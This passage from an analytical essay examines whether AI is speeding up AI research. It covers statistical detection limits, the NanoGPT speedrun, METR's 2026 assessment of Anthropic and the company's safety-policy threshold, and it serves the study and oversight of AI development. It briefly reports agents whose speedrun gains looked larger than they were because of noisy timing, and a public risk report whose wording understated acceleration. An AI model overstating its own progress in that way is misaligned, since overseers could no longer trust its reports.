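If the same numbers are labour uplifts, both claims are much harder to check. An uplift of 3 predicts a speedup of only 1.8, and an uplift of 1.5 predicts a speedup of 1.25.

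| Claim and truth | Predicted residual | True residual | Chance of catching it, exact compute | Chance with 1.5-fold compute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speedup: 3 claimed, 1.5 true | 24.0 | 12.0 | 87% | 42% |
| Research speedup: 1.2 claimed, 2 true | 9.6 | 16.0 | 72% | 40% |
| Labour uplift: 3 claimed, 1.5 true | 14.6 | 10.0 | 35% | 17% |
| Labour uplift: 1.2 claimed, 2 true | 8.8 | 11.7 | 21% | 13% |

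An outsider who must estimate the compute would therefore miss both misstatements of research speedup more often than not, and nearly always miss the misstatements of labour uplift. The figures for labour uplift are optimistic because they assume Greenblatt's equation is exactly right.

A flat residual is only weak evidence against a modest claim. If AI has made research 1.5 times as fast, the residual should rise by 4 points, but even with exact compute figures, the test would find no significant change 62% of the time. If AI had no effect, it would find none 95% of the time. A finding of no significant change is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with no speedup as with a 1.5-times speedup.

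The measured rise is more informative than the verdict. If it is exactly zero, the odds favour "no speedup" by about 4 to 1 with exact compute figures, and by 2 to 1 with the 1.5-fold compute error. For a claimed speedup of 1.2, the same result favours "no speedup" by less than 1.3 to 1 in either case. An analyst should report the range of speedups that the data allow. For a measured rise of zero with exact compute figures, this is from a considerable slowdown to a speedup of about 1.6.

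### Lowering the limit

A developer could lower the detection limit by scoring more models, including unreleased ones and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through development. Doubling the number of models in the later year from eight to sixteen lowers the limit from 1.8 to 1.7 if their errors are independent. Spreading the original eight over two years would lower it to 1.5, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to the time covered but only with the square root of the number of models. Checkpoints from one training run share their data and design, so ten of them may add little more information than one.

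A longer baseline helps for the same reason as a longer later period, if it doesn't start before the change to reasoning models. In the illustrative case, cutting the baseline from two years to one, with the same eight releases, raises the limit from 1.8 to 2.1.

The analyst could fix the break date in advance using evidence other than the scores, such as the month in which agents began to do a large share of a company's research. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, but the date may be wrong. If research doubled in speed six months after the chosen date, the fitted residual for the year would again be 12 points instead of 16, and the test would usually miss a speedup it could otherwise detect. The analyst could allow for the time between research and release, but would have to choose the delay before looking at the results.

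Averaging the change in the residual over four companies would halve the error if the companies' errors were independent, lowering the one-year limit from 1.8 to 1.4. But the companies' scores come from the same benchmarks, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.7. The average also tests whether research has sped up across the industry, not at each company, so one company could exaggerate its speedup undetected.

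Comparing one company with its rivals to remove the effects of shared causes makes the test less precise. If the analyst subtracts the average change of three rivals, independent errors in their trends raise the detection limit to about 2.0.

The most direct remedy is for a developer to train one model with its old training recipe and another with its new one, using the same amount of compute for each, and compare their scores. The difference in scores is the residual for the time between the recipes. This method doesn't rely on released models, and because the developer sets the compute, it doesn't have to estimate how much compute grew.

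Testing for a change of pace takes at least three recipes, for example from 2024, 2025 and 2026:

change in the yearly gain = (2026 score − 2025 score) − (2025 score − 2024 score)

The 2025 score counts twice in the change, so if each score has an independent error of 1 point, the standard error of the change is √(1 + 4 + 1), or 2.4 points. This is no better than with sixteen releases. Running each recipe four times halves the error, which would let the developer detect a speedup of 1.4 without waiting another year. Repeated runs don't remove errors that affect every run of a recipe, such as those from benchmarks that suit the new recipe unusually well.

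The main drawback is cost. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that accurate efficiency figures may require a company to train additional systems it will never use in production, and suggests that concentrating on post-training could make this cheaper. A company could also use smaller models. Twelve runs, each using one hundredth of the flagship's compute, would together use 12% as much compute as the flagship.

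Comparing recipes only in small runs can understate the new recipe's advantage if it works best at large scale. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points under the old recipe and 14 under the new one, a comparison at one hundredth of the flagship's compute would understate the advantage by 8 points, equal to the entire yearly residual in the baseline case. The developer would need at least a few runs close to the flagship's size to rule out this error.

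### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to an equal-compute comparison that anyone can inspect. Contestants train a language model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips, trying to reach a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as fast as possible. The hardware and the target stay the same, so a faster run uses less chip time. According to METR, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, or roughly 4% per record.

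Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, checked how much of the gain came from fewer arithmetic operations and how much from better use of the chips. He used AI tools to estimate, from the contest's logs, how many operations each record took. Better use of the chips accounted for a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, and fewer operations accounted for nearly all the rest. So for this contest, wall-clock time is a good measure of efficiency in the sense used in the four-step test.

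The speedrun avoids much of the error that limits the test for a frontier company, because it produces more than 40 records a year and its hardware is known. But its yearly rate of progress depends on the start date chosen. A 31-fold gain over the contest's 22 months is about 6.6-fold a year. Gundlach spreads the same gain over the seven years since GPT-2, the model the contest's starting point is based on, and gets 1.6-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is four times the second. An analyst who took the contest's pace as evidence that research had accelerated would find a fourfold speedup that came only from the choice of start date.

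Progress in the contest was probably so fast at first because contributors were catching up with several years of existing research in a matter of months. METR found that most of the first 20 records used ideas imported or adapted from that research. From January 2025 onwards, a third of the records introduced new ideas. Over the whole contest, imported ideas sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ones by a further factor of 3.0, and new ones by a further factor of only 1.6.

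The history also provides little evidence of how much AI contributed, because a falling time alone doesn't show who caused it, even when every record is public. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each with a human co-contributor. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, but found them similar to other recent human contributions. It could not tell how much people had guided the agents, how many attempts had failed or how much compute the agents had used. Some of the winning ideas may also have been in the agents' training data.

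Noise can also inflate measured progress. When METR ran agents on the speedrun, starting from a recent record, it timed their final programs again and found that the first timings had overstated the progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to improve on the starting point, but the new timings showed no gain. An agent that tries many small changes and keeps the fastest result is partly selecting lucky runs. A capability index can be biased in the same way if the analyst includes only record-setting models, because a model is more likely to set a record when noise raises its score.

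Gundlach thinks that some contestants over-optimised for the benchmark, and the contest's founder has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to work at larger scales. Others have carried over to larger models. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimiser that contestants invented for the speedrun. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the speedrun's improvements brought almost the same gains as in the small model, but 1.5 billion parameters is still far from frontier scale.

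The contest's fixed dataset excludes gains from better data and better use of it. Gundlach estimates that including these would raise the total gain since GPT-2 from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, though he considers this figure very uncertain. The contest also excludes post-training. A developer could include both by retraining its own recipes at equal compute.

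## The test applied to Anthropic in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, was the first sign that Anthropic's models might be improving faster. In the model's system card, Anthropic gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the break. But it said that people had made the advances behind the jump without significant help from AI, so by its account AI contributed little to the rise in the residual.

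In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Checking claims this way helps avoid giving AI too much credit, but it would probably miss help that nobody thought worth reporting, such as many small pieces of code that let researchers try more ideas.

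### How much extra compute would explain the jump

Outsiders suspected that more training compute explained the gain. Todd had listed an unusually large increase in compute as one possible explanation, and a forum commenter bet that Mythos was simply a much larger model. Another commenter pointed to a cluster of a million of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips, which became available to Anthropic in the second half of 2025. These were guesses, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how much compute the training run had used.

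The scores do show how much extra compute would be needed to explain the jump. A straight line through Anthropic's earlier models rises 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. In the baseline case, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, 3.8 times as much compute as the trend implied would account for all 5.8 points. With the range of slopes Ho and colleagues found, the factor is between 3.0 and 7.6. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a single unusually large run could plausibly explain the jump without any change in the speed of research.

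The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits this explanation because it scored only 1.0 point above the old line. If Anthropic's methods had suddenly improved, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the new methods work best in very large runs. But the gap between the two models is only 4.8 points, and errors in the two scores could account for much of it if AECI scores are about as uncertain as Epoch AI's.

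Later system cards gave ratios below the lowest one for Mythos Preview. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. The highest Mythos ratios came from fits in which very few models determined the second slope. With more models after the break, the estimate fell but stayed well above 1.

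### What METR could see

METR's assessment of November 2026 had much better evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, its team examined Anthropic's internal data, including many of the records that an auditor would need to rule out rival causes. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it received:

- benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models
- training compute in many parts of the development process
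- past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, data efficiency and chip utilisation
- headcount, and which members of staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys of AI uplift by team, counts of code, and spending on AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and met frequently with two of the company's specialists in measuring research acceleration. Anthropic kept some particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld data in a few cases. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the models that matter most to the result.

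KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The outcome does not seem biased towards Anthropic, though, because METR publicly disagreed with the company about how fast it was moving. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

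Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's report, which was about 100 pages long. According to METR, the company did not want confidential details to help its competitors go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to disclose where those conclusions depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

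The hidden evidence might not settle the question even for someone who could read it. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Three unreleased models were especially important to the assessment. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR dated each model by the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz points out that with the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument difficult because they kept scoring above the old trend.

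### The ratio of 1.9 and its alternatives

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, where the goal can be stated clearly and the result can be checked.

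The interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This range illustrates the problem of unequal points on the scale, since the choice of scale can determine whether the pace appears to have nearly tripled or barely increased.

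*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis also includes models from other developers. This is probably because some of those developers were already improving quickly before October 2025, which makes the earlier slope steeper. METR itself cautioned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

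In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope. The data matched quite well with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. He accepted that METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope afterwards. He made the charts with an AI coding tool and expected from the start that Mythos was a jump, so his fit is a useful illustration rather than a rival measurement. Still, about a third of the apparent increase in slope could come from how an analyst treats one model, because treating Mythos as a jump reduces the excess over the earlier slope from 0.9 to 0.63 times that slope.

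dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, and took them to be other checkpoints of the same pretrained models. The paired scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At METR's later slope of about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress. If he is right, the internal models add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because a pair built on the same pretraining shares whatever was unusual about it.

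METR's measurements of public models offer a partial cross-check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found fast improvement in the abilities most relevant to AI research, but warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to measure and to train for, so faster progress on them need not mean equally fast progress on deciding which experiment to run next.

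### A speedup that OpenAI had first

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. Looking at each company separately, he found that the industry's acceleration in 2024, which roughly doubled the pace, came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top of the index. Anthropic's slope showed no such change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. That change is visible in Epoch AI's public index even when internal models are excluded.

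Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, at a different time. If AI help had caused a second acceleration, nostalgebraist would have expected the frontier to move at four times its original pace. He asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't just be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, so his account holds only if the company was late in scaling up the training, not in adopting the method. That is possible, since a company can adopt a method well before it has the chips, data and practice tasks to use it heavily. The fall in the ratio when other developers' models are included also fits his account.

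METR partly agrees. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the line bends, but it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Reinforcement learning may have steepened the slope first, and AI help may then have kept it steep when the early gains ran out. The AECI scores alone would look much the same whichever cause was responsible. METR had Anthropic's own measurements of progress in reinforcement learning and pretraining, which could separate the two causes far better than an index can, but outsiders can't see them.

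### From the slope to the residual

METR, which had access to Anthropic's compute figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders lack these figures, which are the evidence they most need. METR's conclusion is about the rate of growth, so training compute could still have risen a great deal during the year, as long as it rose no faster than before. In that case, the capability gain to subtract for compute is the same in both periods.

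The conclusion is plausible even without the figures. At a ratio of 1.9, the later slope of about 29 points a year implies an earlier one of about 15, which happens to match the baseline case. The later slope therefore includes an extra 13.5 points a year. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, compute growth would have to accelerate from fivefold to more than 100-fold a year to produce that gain. No developer could easily keep that up or hide it from a team with its compute records. With the steepest slope from Ho and colleagues, the required growth is still about 65-fold a year.

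At the low end of the alternatives, however, a slope ratio of 1.1 is an extra 1.5 points a year, and an increase in compute growth from fivefold to sevenfold would be enough to produce that. If the true ratio is that low, ruling out compute as the explanation depends entirely on records that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

With compute growth unchanged, the residual in the baseline case rises from 8 points a year to 21.5 (28.5 − 7). That is 2.7 times as high, so the test implies that research at Anthropic went about 2.7 times as fast, from all causes combined. The table shows the same calculation for the other ratios. Based on Greenblatt's equation, the last column shows how productive staff would have to be if AI were the only cause and research compute had not changed.

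| Slope ratio | Origin | Residual (points a year) | Research speedup | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | Other developers' models included | 14.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | Lower end of METR's interval | 15.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1.63 | dprkay's slope after a jump | 17.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 21.5 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
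| 2.8 | Upper end of METR's interval | 35.0 | 4.4 | 15 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 36.5 | 4.6 | 16 |

Converting the slope ratio into a research speedup adds uncertainty. For the same slope ratio of 1.9, the speedup is 2.3 with the Llama 3.1 slope and 3.1 with the steepest slope. If Anthropic's training compute grew only 1.6-fold a year in both periods, compute explains 2 points in each and the speedup is 2.0. All three speedups exceed the slope ratio because training compute dilutes the effect of research on the index.

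### Twelve times as productive

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12. Under Greenblatt's equation, an uplift of that size would produce a research speedup of 3.9, a residual of 31 points and a slope ratio of 2.56. The measured values are 2.7, 21.5 points and 1.9. On the central estimate, staff overstated their uplift by a factor of two.

However, the test can't establish that. The predicted ratio of 2.56 lies inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval corresponds to an uplift of about 3 to about 15, which is consistent with the staff's answer and with one only a quarter as large. The interval is this wide even with eleven weeks of access and scores for models that nobody outside the company has used. An outsider with public models and estimated compute would get a wider one.

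The polls and the slope also cover different periods, since the polled uplift of 12 describes October 2026 and the slope averages the year since October 2025. According to The Indian Express, staff had reported about half as much uplift a few months earlier, when the best model was Claude Mythos 5. If uplift was 2 for the first half of the year, 6 for the next three months and 12 for the last three, the research speedups are 1.5, 2.7 and 3.9, which average 2.4 over the year. This predicts a residual of 19 points and a slope ratio of 1.74, a little below what METR measured.

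The first of those uplifts is invented, so the agreement is not evidence that the staff are accurate. But it shows that an honest answer of 12 in October can be consistent with a slope ratio of 1.9. Any disagreement should appear in the next year of models. If staff really are 12 times as productive and stay that way, and Greenblatt's equation holds, Anthropic's index should soon rise at more than 2.5 times its old pace.

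Other evidence about productivity is mixed. In the July analysis of Anthropic's merged code, Thomas Kwa of METR put the uplift from coding agents alone above 2x, but he presented this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagreed. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more of them with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup.

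Hiring more staff raises the residual just as making staff more productive does, so part of the 2.7 is due to hiring. METR had headcount data and could allow for this. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It called the figure subjective and very uncertain, and found no consensus among Anthropic's staff on how large AI's share was. The 80% applies only to the end of the period. If other causes produced much of the acceleration in late 2025, AI's share over the whole year must be lower.

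### Research compute and the 80 percent

Tadepalli accepts METR's measurement of the acceleration but disputes how much of it METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute, which Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had a strong reason to increase.

In Greenblatt's equation, which he uses, the value of one more unit of research compute depends on

0.45 × (labour / research compute)^0.55

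Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. If research compute stays the same, each extra unit of compute is worth 2.1 times (4^0.55) as much as before, because researchers have more ideas to test. A company that buys compute until the last unit just pays for itself will keep buying until it has four times as much research compute, which restores the original ratio of effective labour to compute.

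Research then goes 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%, whatever the uplift. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. The result is 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% for everything else, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

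The interviews offer Tadepalli some support. One researcher said that colleagues were no longer short of code and were now limited only by ideas and compute, which gives them good reason to ask for more chips. METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would slow Anthropic over the next year. Tadepalli reads this as evidence for his view, because a company that can add research compute whenever it needs to will never appear short of it.

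The argument's weakest assumption is that Anthropic can get as much compute as it wants at a constant cost. Its extra chips have to come from scarce supply, from training runs or from serving paying customers. If each additional unit costs more than the last, the company stops buying sooner and labour accounts for more of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that labour's share of the joint gain reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling of research compute. If labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, labour's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

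Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic could have been slow to move its chips. Labour would account for 80% of the joint gain only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. He would be "shocked" by that, since he thinks leading developers constantly argue over how to divide their compute. A much larger labour exponent, such as 0.9, could also explain METR's figure. He finds that unlikely because Epoch AI estimates that developers spend less on staff than on research compute, and a company would normally spend most on the input that contributes most.

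These arguments concern what Anthropic had reason to do. The company's records of its actual research compute would settle more of the dispute than any refinement of the theory. The two sides may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth buying, then without AI it would have had neither the added productivity nor the chips, and AI could fairly get credit for both. But if a regulator froze research compute and left the AI in place, the company would lose the part that Tadepalli assigns to compute. He has the second case in mind, and he concludes that rules aimed at research compute would slow AI development more than METR's split suggests.

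Tadepalli's argument greatly changes the four-step test's prediction. If research compute rises in proportion to labour uplift, the research speedup equals the uplift. The measured speedup of 2.7 then implies that staff were 2.7 times as productive, not 6 times. An uplift of 12 with full adjustment would make research 12 times as fast, lift the residual to 96 points a year and make the index rise almost seven times as fast as before. No analysis of Anthropic's scores finds a rise close to that. So for most of the year, either the uplift was much lower than the staff's estimate of 12, or Anthropic added much less research compute than his argument implies.

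### Two risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

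Much of that evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the case the four-step test addresses, a substantial speedup in AI research before full automation. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6. METR's revised review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

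In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

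KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The report's wording misled mostly by the impression it gave, since "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of both 1.97 and 1.2. No test based on capability scores could have caught the understatement, because no method in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR caught it by comparing two versions of the same document.

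### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and requires that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic did not believe in August that it had reached this threshold, while METR thought it plausible that the company had. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it, based on a later assessment by her colleagues.

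The measured slope is too uncertain to distinguish between them. If METR's interval keeps the same proportions, the estimate would have to be above about 2.5 to rule out a true ratio of 2 or less, and below about 1.4 to rule out 2 or more. The estimate is 1.9, almost midway between those thresholds. Another few months of models would narrow the interval, but would not resolve the uncertainty about task difficulty, where alternative assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

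The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. METR compared the last year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that this period may have been slow. The policy refers instead to the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained. If that rate was only 10% above METR's baseline, the ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.7. But an acceleration that Anthropic merely expects also counts under the policy, and METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. METR was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

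The condition about the cause is harder to apply than the one about the rate. If AI caused 80% of the excess pace, AI alone would have raised the slope to 1.72 times the old one. With Tadepalli's 44%, the figure would be 1.4 times, so both estimates fall short of a doubling. If the policy requires AI to account for a doubling by itself, Anthropic is probably below the threshold on METR's central figures. If a doubling from all causes is enough, provided that AI is plausibly the main one, Anthropic is very close to the threshold or past it. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend on the second reading.

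Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, did not contest METR's main findings. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

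That defence is somewhat convincing for descriptions of particular methods. It is less convincing for the growth factors of Anthropic's training compute and research compute in each period, because they reveal little about how to train a better model. Outsiders need these two figures most to repeat the test. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against the threshold.
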